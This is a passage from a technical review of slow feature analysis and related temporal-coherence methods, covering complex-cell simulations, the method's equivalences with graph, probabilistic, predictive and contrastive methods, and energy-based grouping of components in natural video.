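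Wiskott derived a second version to compare with simulations that he and Sejnowski had run. In these, patterns moved across a network's one-dimensional artificial retina, with blank intervals in between. The output has to be constant during the blanks, because the input is, and the best remaining solution is half a sine wave during each pattern. If all the patterns stay in view equally long, these half waves are equally slow and can mix, so that each output responds to every pattern with a different sign and size. The simulated outputs looked much like this. Wiskott found it "somewhat suspicious" that a theory without any input could predict them so well. He attributed the match to the network's tendency towards the free responses, as far as its input and functions allow. He took a perfect match to be a clear sign of overfitting, which did occur with three or four training patterns. With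 20, the match was looser and the network generalised fairly well to new patterns.

Measuring slowness on held-out data guards against overfitting. A cosine of elapsed time that SFA has fitted to chance patterns in one recording will not stay slow on another.

### Complex cells from moving images

Berkes and Wiskott ran the best-known test of SFA on images, a simulation to find out whether slowness could account for the complex cells of V1. The standard model of a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two filters. Each filter is a Gabor wavelet, a striped patch that fades out towards its borders, and the two differ only in the position of their stripes, by a quarter of a cycle. This sum is the energy of a plane, as in the test signal, with the position of the edge in the image as the phase.

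They made their sequences from 36 photographs of natural scenes. A 16 × 16 pixel window moved across a photograph, and at every frame it shifted, rotated and zoomed by random amounts. The standard deviation was 3.56 pixels for the shift in each direction and 0.12 radians, about 7 degrees, for the rotation. Each input was a pair of successive frames, so that the functions could respond to motion. PCA reduced the 512 pixel values to 100 numbers, which kept 93% of the variance, and the quadratic expansion turned these into 5,150 functions. The 250,000 training frames gave nearly 50 frames for every function, far too many for the outputs to become free responses. On 400,000 new frames the outputs stayed slow and largely kept their order.

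Berkes and Wiskott analysed the 100 slowest functions, since later ones varied almost as fast as the pixels. Two of the 100 measured the average brightness and its square. For the other 98, the image that drove the output most strongly looked like a Gabor wavelet, and the output hardly changed when the stripes shifted. Physiologists quantify this by drifting a striped pattern across a cell's field of view and dividing the amplitude of the response's oscillation by the average response. They classify a cell as complex if this ratio is below 1. The largest ratio among the 100 functions was 0.16.

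Many functions also had properties that the standard two-filter model lacks. Some responded to motion in one direction only, and ten responded at least 20% less when the stripes grew beyond a certain length, as some real cells do. However, real complex cells differ widely in how narrow a range of stripe widths they respond to, while most of the simulated ones were similar in this respect. Berkes and Wiskott suspected that this was partly due to their small images and the reduction by PCA.

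To separate the effect of the images from that of the window's movement, Berkes and Wiskott repeated the simulation with single frames and every combination of the three movements. Gabor-like functions appeared only when the window shifted, and shifts alone were enough to produce them. Rotation, alone or with zoom, gave circular patterns, and zoom alone gave small spots in the centre of the image. Neither is found in V1. Shifts alone were not quite enough for realistic cells, because the preferred patterns filled the entire window. Adding zoom, and especially rotation, made them more compact.

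The photographs mattered much less. When Berkes and Wiskott replaced them with random noise that had the same mix of coarse and fine detail, the results were almost identical, so the functions depend little on the objects in the scenes. SFA pools features that the movement turns into one another, and here the experimenters had chosen the movement. The result isn't circular, because the algorithm had no built-in definition of a shift and no built-in Gabor wavelets. But the groups found by slowness do depend on which changes are common in the data.

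In another control relevant to the mixing problem, Berkes and Wiskott mixed their 100 functions by a rotation. The mixtures were still insensitive to shifts of the stripes, with ratios up to 0.37, but they were less orderly, and some responded to several unrelated orientations, unlike real complex cells. In the original simulation, the functions had different values of $\Delta$, and ordering them by these values had kept them from mixing.

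### Slowness with subspaces of fixed size

One way to prevent mixing is to restrict the form of each output. In slow subspace analysis, each output is the sum of exactly two squared filters with equal weights, and the method adjusts all the pairs together to make their energies as slow as possible on average. This removes the tie on the two-plane signal. The correct pairs have $\Delta=0.2$ each, and a weighted mixture of their energies is ruled out because it would need four filters. The energy of a plane that cuts across the two true ones varies faster. For example, the plane spanned by $s_1+s_3$ and $s_2+s_4$ has $\Delta=0.38$, because a phase-dependent term remains whenever both gates are open. The method requires choosing the size of the subspaces beforehand.

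Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, applied this method to small image patches and examined all 60 pairs of filters it found, whereas earlier work had mostly shown a few. When the patches shifted at random by up to two pixels, each pair consisted of two waves with nearly the same orientation and stripe width, about a quarter of a cycle apart. These waves are correctly paired, because a shift moves the response around a circle in their plane and leaves the energy roughly constant. With artificial patches that wrapped around at the edges, so that shifts brought in no new content, the energies became constant to within numerical precision. Rotating the patches instead gave waves that run around the centre, and rescaling them gave waves concentrated near the borders.

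But the filters for shifts were waves that covered the whole patch, unlike the compact fields of real complex cells, and natural films did not produce compact filters either. Lies and colleagues compared them with the filters from independent subspace analysis, which has the same paired structure but makes the energies sparse instead of slow. The two sets looked very different, and only sparseness tended to produce compact filters. The researchers concluded that sparseness had mostly determined the shape of the filters in earlier models that combined the two goals. This is a fair challenge to slowness as an explanation of V1, but less of a challenge to slowness as a way of grouping, because the method did put the right waves together.

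## What slowness is equivalent to: graph neighbours, prediction and probabilistic models

SFA found the right planes in the two-plane test signal, although its objective does not involve planes. Methods based on graphs, probability models, prediction, reinforcement learning and contrastive training produce the same functions as SFA under certain conditions. Their derivations make it easier to see which properties of a signal the slowness criterion is sensitive to.

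A signal with four states is enough to follow all of them. States 1 and 2 form one cluster, and states 3 and 4 form another. At each step the signal stays where it is with probability 0.45, moves to the other state of its cluster with probability 0.45, and moves to each state of the other cluster with probability 0.05. The transition matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.45&0.05&0.05\\0.45&0.45&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.45&0.45\\0.05&0.05&0.45&0.45\end{pmatrix},$$

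and all four states are equally common.

A function of the state is a list $y$ of four numbers, and $Py$ lists the average value one step later from each starting state. If $Py=\rho y$, the next value is on average $\rho$ times the present one. For a function with zero mean, $\rho$ is its autocorrelation at lag one, and $\Delta=2-2\rho$. The eigenvalues of $P$ are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The first belongs to the constant function, which SFA rules out. The second belongs to $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which labels the clusters. This label jumps by 2 on one step in ten, so its $\Delta$ is $0.1\times4=0.4$. The other two eigenvectors, $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$, distinguish states within a cluster and vary as fast as noise.

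### Neighbours on a graph

Laplacian eigenmaps lay out data so that similar points end up close together. The method gives each pair of points $t$ and $t'$ a weight $W_{tt'}$, which often falls with the distance between them. It then assigns each point a number $y_t$, choosing the numbers to minimise $\sum_{t,t'}W_{tt'}(y_t-y_{t'})^2$ under constraints much like those of SFA, so pairs with large weights get similar numbers.

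Sprekeler (2011), in *On the Relation of Slow Feature Analysis and Laplacian Eigenmaps*, showed that slow features solve this problem for a particular choice of links. Let $p(x,x')$ be the probability that the signal is in state $x$ at one step and $x'$ at the next. In a long recording whose statistics do not drift, the time average in SFA's objective becomes an average over pairs of states:

$$\Delta(g)=\sum_{x,x'}p(x,x')\,\big(g(x)-g(x')\big)^2 .$$

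The eigenmap objective, averaged over many points drawn from $p(x)$, is the same expression with $p(x)\,p(x')\,W(x,x')$ in place of $p(x,x')$. The two are identical if

$$W(x,x')=\frac{p(x,x')}{p(x)\,p(x')} .$$

The weight is the ratio of how often one state follows another to how often it would do so by chance. In the four-state example, it is $0.45/0.25=1.8$ within a cluster and $0.05/0.25=0.2$ between clusters. The weight does not depend on how similar two states look.

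The full equivalence also requires a function class rich enough to give every state its own value. With a more limited class, such as quadratic functions, SFA only approximates the eigenmap.

If no state ever recurs, the graph is a single path that links each moment to the ones before and after it. The smoothest functions on a long path are cosines, which are Wiskott's free responses. Sprekeler warns that eigenmaps with links based only on time would overfit in this way.

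The graph also doesn't record which state came first, because the squared difference is the same in both directions, so a recording played backwards has the same slow features. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott, 2025) makes this explicit by replacing the probability of each transition with the average of the two directions.

Because the links depend only on the order of the data, an experimenter can choose them. Sprekeler describes how others have used SFA for classification by ordering the training examples so that members of the same class mostly follow one another. Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2015) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of the Optimal Free Responses of Graph-Based SFA* that if there are no links between $C$ classes, the slowest outputs are $C-1$ functions that are constant within each class.

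### Maximum likelihood

Turner and Sahani (2007) derived linear SFA from a probabilistic model of how the data arise. In the notation of Nicolaou, Zafeiriou and Pantic (2013), in *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Component Analysis*, hidden signals $y_n$ drift independently, and the observed data are a linear mixture of them plus noise:

$$y_n(t)=\lambda_n\,y_n(t-1)+\eta_n(t),\qquad x(t)=W^{-1}y(t)+\epsilon(t).$$

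All the noise is Gaussian, and each $\lambda_n$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that $\eta_n$ has variance $1-\lambda_n^2$, which gives each hidden signal unit variance, and that the observation noise $\epsilon$ shrinks to nothing. Then $y=Wx$, and for a long recording the log-likelihood per step is, apart from a constant,

$$\log|\det W|-\sum_n\frac{(1-\lambda_n)^2\langle y_n^2\rangle+\lambda_n\big\langle(y_n(t)-y_n(t-1))^2\big\rangle}{2(1-\lambda_n^2)} .$$

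The last average is the squared change that SFA minimises. The determinant takes the place of SFA's constraints, because it falls to zero if an output vanishes or duplicates another.

When the $\lambda_n$ all differ, setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero requires any two outputs to be uncorrelated at the same step and, averaged over the two directions of time, at a lag of one step. SFA's outputs meet both conditions, as do those of second-order independent component analysis with a single lag. In *What is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?*, Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) proved that this method is equivalent to linear SFA. At the maximum, the output with the largest $\lambda_n$ takes the slowest direction.

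The scale can still be wrong. An output with autocorrelation $\rho$ ends up with variance

$$\frac{1-\lambda_n^2}{1+\lambda_n^2-2\lambda_n\rho},$$

which is 2.1 for $\rho=0.9$ and $\lambda_n=0.5$. It approaches 1 as $\lambda_n$ goes to zero. This explains an odd condition that Schüler and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*, report for Turner and Sahani's result: the hidden dynamics must approach white noise, mainly to correct the scale.

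The model also shows that linear SFA leaves out energy coherence between components. The model's hidden signals are independent, so the energy coherence between any two of them is zero at every lag. But energy coherence is what groups components into a plane in the test signal, so a researcher who took the model literally would have no reason to look for groups.

Nicolaou and colleagues relate the model to other methods by changing only which hidden values depend on one another. Linking hidden values at consecutive time steps gives SFA, linking them across all time steps gives PCA, and linking those of nearby data points gives a linear version of Laplacian eigenmaps.

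Schüler and Wiskott extended the probabilistic approach to nonlinear functions, at the price of an exact equivalence. They assume that a hidden vector follows a random walk, $z_t\sim\mathcal N(z_{t-1},I)$, and use an encoder network $g$ to estimate it from the current input alone, as $\mathcal N(g(x_t),I)$. The usual training objective for such a model rewards accurate reconstruction of the input and penalises the divergence between the estimate and the random walk. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, that divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Averaging over the uncertainty in $z_{t-1}$ adds a constant, which cancels, and leaves

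$$\text{reconstruction}-\tfrac12\sum_t\|g(x_t)-g(x_{t-1})\|^2 .$$

Here reconstruction has to prevent collapse. A constant code would reconstruct the input poorly because it carries no information about it, and so would a very small code, because the encoder's noise has a fixed variance and would obscure the signal. The result is a compromise between accuracy and slowness, and the outputs need not be uncorrelated or have unit variance.

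### Prediction

A slow signal is easy to predict, since its next value will be close to its present one. Creutzig and Sprekeler (2008), in *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle*, turned this observation into an equivalence. They compress the current input $X_t$ into a noisy linear code $Y_t=AX_t+\xi$ and minimise

$$I(X_t;Y_t)-\beta\,I(Y_t;X_{t+1}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term is the cost of the code and the second rewards information about the next input. The number $\beta>1$ sets the exchange rate. This is a version of the information bottleneck, a general method for keeping only the relevant part of a signal.

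Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the input and $K$ its covariance with the next input. For Gaussian signals, the best code uses eigenvectors of the matrix that gives the share of present variance still unknown once one knows the next input. If the statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, $K$ is symmetric and this matrix is

$$I-(KC^{-1})^2,$$

with $I$ now the identity matrix. The corresponding matrix for linear SFA is $2I-2KC^{-1}$. Both have the same eigenvectors, so both methods find the same components. A component with autocorrelation $\rho$ has eigenvalue $1-\rho^2$ in the first problem and $2-2\rho$ in the second.

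The information bottleneck also determines how much of each component to keep. A component enters the code only once $\beta$ exceeds $1/\rho^2$, which is 1.23 for $\rho=0.9$ and 4 for $\rho=0.5$. SFA gives every output the same variance, however little that output predicts.

The two-plane test signal shows how much depends on the Gaussian assumption. Its raw components have no autocorrelation, so the linear Gaussian calculation gives zero predictive information. But the components determine exactly whether a gate is open, and knowing that gives 0.35 bits of information about whether it will be open at the next step. Creutzig and Sprekeler address this by expanding the input first, as nonlinear SFA does, and describe the result as a Gaussian approximation to the full prediction problem.

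### The successor representation

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the successor representation describes a state by how often the agent will visit each state from there on. A discount factor $\gamma<1$ makes later visits count for less. If the agent's behaviour gives the transition matrix $P$, the matrix of discounted visits is

$$S=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^kP^k=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

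If $Py=\rho y$, then $P^ky=\rho^ky$, and summing the series gives $Sy=y/(1-\gamma\rho)$. So $S$ has the same eigenvectors as $P$. In *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) show the equivalence with SFA for inputs in which each state has its own component. When the chain has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, the slow features are the leading eigenvectors of $S$ after the constant one.

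With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that starts in state 1 of the example can expect 3.9 discounted visits to state 1 (counting the current one), 2.9 to its partner and 1.6 to each state of the other cluster. The cluster label is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue 3.6, and the differences within a cluster have eigenvalue 1.

SFA measures change over a single time step, while $S$ covers all future steps. They agree for a Markov chain because the next state depends only on the present one, so the one-step probabilities determine all later ones. They may not agree for a signal with a longer memory. For example, two features of a text could have the same autocorrelation from one token to the next, while one fades after a sentence and the other lasts for pages.

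The slow functions depend on the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings. Schüler and colleagues examined this for agents that head for a goal instead of wandering at random. Such agents spend much more time in some states than in others, and the size of a slow feature in a state depends on how often the agent visits it.

### The spectral contrastive loss

Contrastive losses avoid collapse by pushing unpaired examples apart. HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, analysed a loss of this kind in which the pairs are two altered versions of the same image. With successive frames as the pairs instead, and with both orders of each pair counted equally, the loss is

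$$L(f)=-2\sum_{x,x'}p(x,x')\,f(x)^\top f(x')+\sum_{x,x'}p(x)\,p(x')\,\big(f(x)^\top f(x')\big)^2 .$$

The first term rewards similar outputs for states that follow one another. The second penalises outputs that are far from perpendicular for two states drawn independently. Completing the square shows that, apart from a constant, $L(f)$ equals

$$\sum_{x,x'}\left(\frac{p(x,x')}{\sqrt{p(x)\,p(x')}}-\sqrt{p(x)\,p(x')}\;f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2 .$$

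Training therefore makes $f(x)^\top f(x')$ approximate the link weight $p(x,x')/(p(x)p(x'))$ that Sprekeler found. If the network can compute any function and has $k$ outputs, the best solution uses the $k$ eigenvectors of $P$ with the largest positive eigenvalues, each scaled by $\sqrt\rho$. If the chain's statistics differ between the two directions, the averaged transitions replace $P$. In the example, two outputs are enough, with values $(1,\,0.89)$ for states 1 and 2 and $(1,\,-0.89)$ for states 3 and 4. Their inner products are 1.8 within a cluster and 0.2 between clusters, which are exactly the link weights.

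Rotating all the outputs together doesn't change any inner product, so it doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore allows outputs that mix functions with different values of $\Delta$, and a single output unit may not correspond to any one slow feature, even when the network as a whole has found all of them. SFA orders its outputs by slowness, so it mixes only functions that are equally slow. It also doesn't need a term that pushes unpaired points apart, because whitening prevents collapse. *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* contrasts SFA with earlier methods on this point.

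### Predictable but not slow

Creutzig and Sprekeler's two eigenvalues give the same order of components only when no autocorrelation is negative. A signal with $\rho=-0.9$, which nearly reverses its sign at every step, is just as predictable as one with $\rho=0.9$, since both have $1-\rho^2=0.19$. But their values of $\Delta$ are 3.8 and 0.2, so SFA ranks the reversing signal behind white noise and the other near the top.

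They expect this difference to disappear in continuous time, where a signal can't jump from one value to its opposite. The difference still matters for text, which has no intermediate values between tokens. For example, two articles rarely appear in a row in English, so a component that marks articles has a slightly negative autocorrelation.

The problem is worse when the features rotate. Suppose a point in a plane turns by 90 degrees at each step and shrinks to 0.9 of its length, and fresh Gaussian noise then restores the lost variance. The point's present position accounts for 81% of the variance of its next one. Yet the autocorrelation between consecutive steps is zero along every direction in the plane, because the turn moves each coordinate's value into the other coordinate. Linear SFA therefore gives $\Delta=2$ for every direction, the same as for white noise. The equivalence fails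 because the rotation would run the opposite way if time were reversed.

Squaring the components recovers the plane. Its energy has an autocorrelation of 0.81, so quadratic SFA finds it with $\Delta=0.38$. The energy coherence between the two components is also 0.81 at lag one, but zero at lag zero, so lagged energies reveal a group that co-activation misses. This does not establish that the two components should be grouped, because the coordinates are independent at any single moment, which makes the plane separable under Engels and colleagues' definition.

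*Graph-based Predictable Feature Analysis* (Weghenkel, Fischer and Wiskott, 2016) describes three methods that look for predictability directly rather than through slowness. Forecastable component analysis looks for signals whose power is concentrated at a few frequencies. Predictable feature analysis looks for signals that a weighted sum of past values predicts well. The paper's own graph-based method looks for signals that take similar values after similar pasts. Its graph links the moments that follow similar pasts, whereas SFA links each moment to the next.

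Weghenkel and Wiskott compared SFA with all three on real-world data sets in *Slowness as a Proxy for Temporal Predictability* (2018). The predictability of the features was highly correlated across methods, and they concluded that SFA in effect extracts predictable features. That makes slowness a reasonable stand-in for prediction in recordings like theirs. The result doesn't rule out the counterexamples above, and it is only weak evidence about sequences of tokens.

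### Sets of states and sets of directions

The graph equivalence complicates grouping because, when the function class is unrestricted, the slow functions depend only on which states follow which, not on the vectors that represent those states.

For example, one could represent the four states by four perpendicular vectors (four separate features), four points on a circle (a feature in a plane) or four points on a line (a one-dimensional feature). The transition matrix is the same in all three cases, so the slowest output is always the label $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which can't be used to tell the arrangements apart.

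Like the trace rule, slowness can therefore join features that have separate axes. It can also split a single feature. For example, if Saturday appears in text mostly near Sunday, and the working days mostly near one another, a slow output will separate the weekend from the working week, even though all seven days lie in one plane.

The restriction to quadratic functions tied slowness to directions in the two-plane signal, but the behaviour of the phase was just as important. While a gate is open, the signal jumps at random around the whole circle, so any point on the circle can follow any other, and together the points span the right plane.

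Suppose instead that the phase stays constant while the gate is open and takes a new value each time the gate reopens. The planes and the distribution of the signal at any single moment are unchanged, but each component now has an autocorrelation of 0.91, slightly above the 0.90 of the plane's energy. Eight combinations of the 14 functions in the quadratic list tie for slowest at $\Delta=0.18$, including all four raw components. Because they tie, SFA can mix them across the two planes. The energies that identify the planes come after them, at $\Delta=0.20$.

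## Energy coherence: components that are active together over time

SFA works poorly with a fixed phase because it ranks signed values and energies on the same scale. One can instead work with energies from the start and ignore whether the signed values persist.

### From values to energies

A filter that responds to edges of one orientation gives a positive or negative output depending on which side of the edge is brighter and where the edge falls. As an edge drifts across the filter, the output stays strong for several frames but may change sign. Hurri (2003), in *Computational Models Relating Properties of Visual Neurons to Natural Stimulus Statistics*, points out that most movements of objects look much like this drift through a small window, even when the object rotates or bends. The magnitude of the output is therefore a better guide than its signed value to whether the edge is still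 there.

Hurri and Hyvärinen (2003), in *Simple-Cell-like Receptive Fields Maximize Temporal Coherence in Natural Video*, made this into a criterion, which they call temporal response strength correlation. Each filter $w_k$ gives a component $s_k(t)=w_k^\top x(t)$, and the filters maximise

$$f(W)=\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[g(s_k(t))\,g(s_k(t-\Delta t))\big],$$

where $g$ can be the square, or $\ln\cosh$, which grows more slowly and so gives less weight to outliers. Every component must have unit variance, and different components must be uncorrelated, as in SFA. The difference lies in $g$. If one replaced it with the signed value itself, $f$ would be the sum of the components' autocorrelations, which linear SFA maximises.

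With the square as $g$ and unit variance, the average energy is 1, so each term equals

$$1+E_{kk}(\Delta t)\,\mathrm{var}(s_k^2).$$

A component can therefore score well because its energy persists, or because its energy varies a lot, as when the component is usually near zero and occasionally very large. Körding, Kayser and colleagues (2003) note in *How Are Complex Cell Properties Adapted to the Statistics of Natural Stimuli?* that the criterion favours sparse as well as stable responses.

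On the two-plane test signal, value persistence is zero everywhere, but each component scaled to unit variance scores $0.091\times\tfrac14/0.05^2=9.1$. An equal mixture of $s_1$ and $s_3$, which come from different planes, scores 5.05. The criterion also works when the phase stays fixed while the gate is open. A single component then scores 13.7 and the mixture 8.2, so they no longer tie as they did under SFA.

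But this only separates the planes from each other. An equal mixture of $s_1$ and $s_2$ has the same score as either of them, so the axes within a plane remain arbitrary. And since $f$ has no term that involves two different components, it gives no information about which of the four belong together.

### What the criterion finds in natural video

Hurri describes the data as 216 television clips of 192 seconds each, at 25 frames per second, more than half of them about wildlife. The researchers kept 129 clips to reduce the influence of buildings and other human-made things. In one version of the experiment, Hurri and Hyvärinen took 200,000 pairs of 16 × 16 pixel patches from the same position, one frame (40 milliseconds) apart. PCA reduced the 256 pixel values to 160 numbers, which kept 95% of the variance. The function $g$ was $\ln\cosh$.

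The resulting filters were compact, oriented and varied in size, like the receptive fields of simple cells. When the researchers maximised the linear autocorrelation of values instead of using magnitudes, they got waves that resembled the basis functions of a Fourier transform.

The contribution of time is less clear. At a lag of zero, with the square as $g$, the criterion is the sum of the components' fourth moments, a standard measure of sparseness. If video hardly changed within 40 milliseconds, maximising energy coherence would be little more than sparse coding on still images. To address this, Hurri and Hyvärinen filtered the video over time to emphasise changes, and in a control they also removed from each pair of patches the part that stayed the same. The learned filters remained similar. They also remained similar at a lag of 120 milliseconds, but at 480 and 960 milliseconds they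 began to lose their compactness and then their orientation. Randomly paired patches gave only noise. This is expected, at least with the square as $g$, because two unrelated patches give every unit-variance filter the same average score of 1.

These controls show that the method uses the relation between frames, but not that time is needed to find the filters, since independent component analysis (ICA) of the same patches gives filters with much the same range of orientations and sizes. Kawanabe and Müller (2005), in *Estimating Functions for Blind Separation When Sources Have Variance Dependencies*, also showed that many ICA algorithms still work, under mild conditions, when the activity levels of the sources depend on one another. For finding single components, energy coherence is therefore an alternative to sparseness rather than an improvement on it. It can help with grouping only through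 terms that involve two components.

### A model with links between components

Suppose that two filters have the same orientation but slightly different positions. A line that drifts past them excites both in one frame and both again in the next, though the signs may change. Each filter's magnitude therefore helps predict the other's a moment later. To include such links, Hurri and Hyvärinen built a model with two layers. In the first, the magnitudes of all components follow a multivariate autoregression,

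$$|s(t)|=M\,|s(t-\Delta t)|+v(t),$$

where $|s(t)|$ is the vector of absolute values and $v(t)$ is noise, cut off where it would make a magnitude negative. The model then gives each component a random sign, and the second layer adds up the image features: $x(t)=A\,s(t)$. The random signs make the components uncorrelated, so all the links between them are in the matrix $M$. (Hurri's thesis describes a later version in which a component keeps its previous sign with some fixed probability.)

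Fitting the model alternates between two steps. With the filters held fixed, the estimate of $M$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$M=C(\Delta t)\,C(0)^{-1}.$$

Here $C(0)$ contains the covariances of the magnitudes within a step, and $C(\Delta t)$ those between one step and the step $\Delta t$ earlier. This is also the best linear predictor of the present magnitudes from the earlier ones. With $M$ held fixed, the filters then change so as to increase

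$$\sum_{i,j}M(i,j)\,\mathrm{cov}\big(|s_i(t)|,\,|s_j(t-\Delta t)|\big).$$

Unlike the first criterion, this sum includes pairs of different components. Hurri and Hyvärinen arrived at it heuristically, without a rigorous derivation, and checked in simulations that it recovers a known model.

For the two-plane signal with its true components, the formula gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.45&0&0\\0.45&0.45&0&0\\0&0&0.45&0.45\\0&0&0.45&0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

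The two planes appear as two blocks, and all the entries within a block are equal. This is because the phase is new at every step, so $|s_2|$ predicts the next $|s_1|$ as well as $|s_1|$ itself does.

The matrix is less tidy for natural video. Hurri and Hyvärinen treated its entries as similarities and laid out the filters on a flat map using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items near each other. The filters again looked like simple cells. Neighbours on the map mostly had similar orientations and nearby positions in the image. A complex cell is thought to pool the outputs of simple cells related in this way. The map also had some larger-scale order, with horizontal filters on the left and vertical ones on the right. This model learned both the filters and their grouping from the data, whereas earlier two-layer models had fixed one or the other in advance.

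The evidence for pooling is only qualitative, though. The researchers judged the map by eye, after enlarging some tight clusters to make them visible. $M$ also contains graded similarities rather than groups, so anyone who wants subspaces has to choose the boundaries between them. In video there may be no sharp boundaries, since a drifting line passes from one filter to the next.

### Why a lag can help

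The two-plane signal shows what a lag adds to co-activation within a step.

Take the squares of $s_1$ and $s_2$. Each has mean 0.05 and variance 0.035. While the gate is open, their product is $\cos^2\varphi_A\sin^2\varphi_A$, which averages $\tfrac18$. The gate is open on 10% of steps, so the covariance within a step is

$$0.1\times\tfrac18-0.05^2=0.01,$$

and the correlation is $E_{12}(0)=0.01/0.035=0.29$.

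One step later the phase is new and independent of the old one. The earlier $s_1^2$ is then related to $s_2^2$ only through the gate, exactly as it is to its own next value. The covariance is therefore the same 0.02025 as for a single square, and $E_{12}(1)=0.02025/0.035=0.58$. For $s_1$ and $s_3$ both correlations are zero, because the planes have independent gates and phases. (Two planes that shared a gate would not come apart like this.)

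The within-step value is lower because the squared cosine and sine sum to 1 while the gate is open, so if one is 0.9 the other is 0.1. The open gate raises both squares above zero, which increases their correlation, but this constraint reduces it. After one step the constraint's effect is gone, while most of the gate's persistence remains. The lagged correlation stays above 0.29 up to a lag of seven steps. Either statistic finds the right pairs in a long enough recording, but the lag doubles the correlation, so roughly a quarter as much data is enough to distinguish it from zero.

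More generally, let the gate be open on a fraction $p$ of steps, with autocorrelation $\rho$ at lag one. Then

$$E_{12}(0)=\frac{1-2p}{3-2p},\qquad E_{12}(1)=\frac{2(1-p)\rho}{3-2p}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, this gives the following values.

| Gate open | Correlation within a step | Correlation at lag one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 70% | −0.25 | 0.34 |
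| 90% | −0.67 | 0.15 |

When the gate is open exactly half the time, the two influences cancel, so the same-step correlation is zero and useless for grouping. When the gate is open more often than that, the correlation is negative, and a method that groups positively correlated energies would put the two components of one circle into different groups. The lagged correlation stays positive as long as the gate sometimes closes.

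However, most features that interest researchers are rare, and for them the advantage is smaller than you might expect from the table. As $p$ approaches zero, the correlation within a step approaches $\tfrac13$ and the lagged correlation approaches $\tfrac23\rho$. The lag therefore helps only if the gate's autocorrelation $\rho$ is above one half, which rules out features that are usually active for a single step.

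The phase also has to change over time for the lagged correlation to be high. If it stays fixed while the gate is open, a large cosine is followed by a small sine at the next step, and the lagged correlation is 0.25, slightly below the correlation within a step. Longer lags lower it further. If the phase turns by 90 degrees at every step, the lagged correlation rises to 0.90, because a large cosine is followed by a large sine.

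$M$ does even worse with a fixed phase. Its diagonal entries become 0.905, and the entries that should link $s_1$ to $s_2$ are about −0.005. Given the previous magnitude of $s_1$, that of $s_2$ adds almost nothing to the prediction. So a regression matrix can miss a plane that simple energy correlations still show, and it seems safer to look at both when grouping.

### Slow subspaces from video

Slow subspace analysis learns pairs of filters whose pooled energy is slow. Kayser, Einhäuser and colleagues (2001), in *Extracting Slow Subspaces from Natural Videos Leads to Complex Cells*, had already tried the idea with groups of four on video from a camera mounted on a cat's head. Each of their five units computed

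$$A_i(t)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\big(w_{ij}^\top x(t)\big)^2},$$

and training adjusted the filters to minimise the mean squared change of each $A_i$ between frames, divided by its variance. The data were 11,000 pairs of 10 × 10 pixel patches from consecutive frames, 40 milliseconds apart. PCA and whitening reduced each patch to 30 numbers.

After training, each unit's four filters had the same preferred orientation but different positions. Each unit therefore responded to a bar of its orientation at any of several positions, like a complex cell. It also responded equally to bright and dark bars, but that results from the squaring, not from training.

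When Kayser and colleagues shuffled the pairs, the filters lost this structure, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. They also increased the gap between paired frames to as many as 24 frames, or nearly a second. As the gap grew, the units became less selective for orientation and more selective for position. Changing the number of principal components made little difference to either measure. With more components, though, most of the five units had similar preferences, so the experiment shows that such groups exist in video but doesn't provide a full set of them.

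This objective uses the same energy correlations as before. For two components with the same energy statistics, whose lagged correlation is the same in both directions, the autocorrelation of the summed energy is

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(s_1^2+s_2^2,\ \text{the same sum }\tau\text{ steps later}\big)=\frac{E_{11}(\tau)+E_{12}(\tau)}{1+E_{12}(0)} .$$

For the right pair in the test signal, this ratio is $(0.58+0.58)/1.29=0.90$, which equals the gate's autocorrelation. Kayser and colleagues took the square root of the energy, but that makes no difference here because the gate is always 0 or 1. The pooled energy is slowest when the two components' energies are strongly correlated across steps and weakly correlated within a step.

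Kayser and colleagues noticed that independent subspace analysis had given similar filters on still photographs, but they left open how far its goal of sparseness is equivalent to slowness. The formula suggests that the two goals conflict in at least one respect. A pooled energy is sparser when its parts are large at the same moment, so a high $E_{12}(0)$ increases sparseness but reduces slowness.

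Körding and colleagues compared stability and sparseness as goals, using more video from the cat's camera. They trained 100 units, each with two filters, to keep each unit's pooled energy stable and the units uncorrelated with one another. In most units, the two filters ended up about a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the standard model of a complex cell. To isolate the effect of this offset, they fixed the filters as Gabor wavelets and varied only the offset between their stripes. Stability was highest at a quarter of a cycle, while sparseness peaked far from the arrangement found in real cells.

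They also measured how much a unit's response to drifting stripes fluctuates relative to its average. This ratio had a mean of 0.41 for the stable units, 0.40 for real complex cells, and 0.65 for units trained for sparseness on the same video. The stable units matched real cells less closely in the range of orientations they responded to, which was 38 degrees wide, compared with about 56 for real cells.

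It is less clear that the studies agree on the filters' shape. Körding and colleagues found compact, roughly round filters, and reported that these stayed compact when they removed the soft-edged window applied to each unit's input patch. This conflicts with the patch-wide waves that Lies and colleagues later obtained. The two studies used different films and constraints, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. They agree on which filters belong together, but both fixed the size of the groups in advance. Kayser and colleagues suggested letting the size change during training, but left this for later research.

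## The bubbles model: activity contiguous in time and across components

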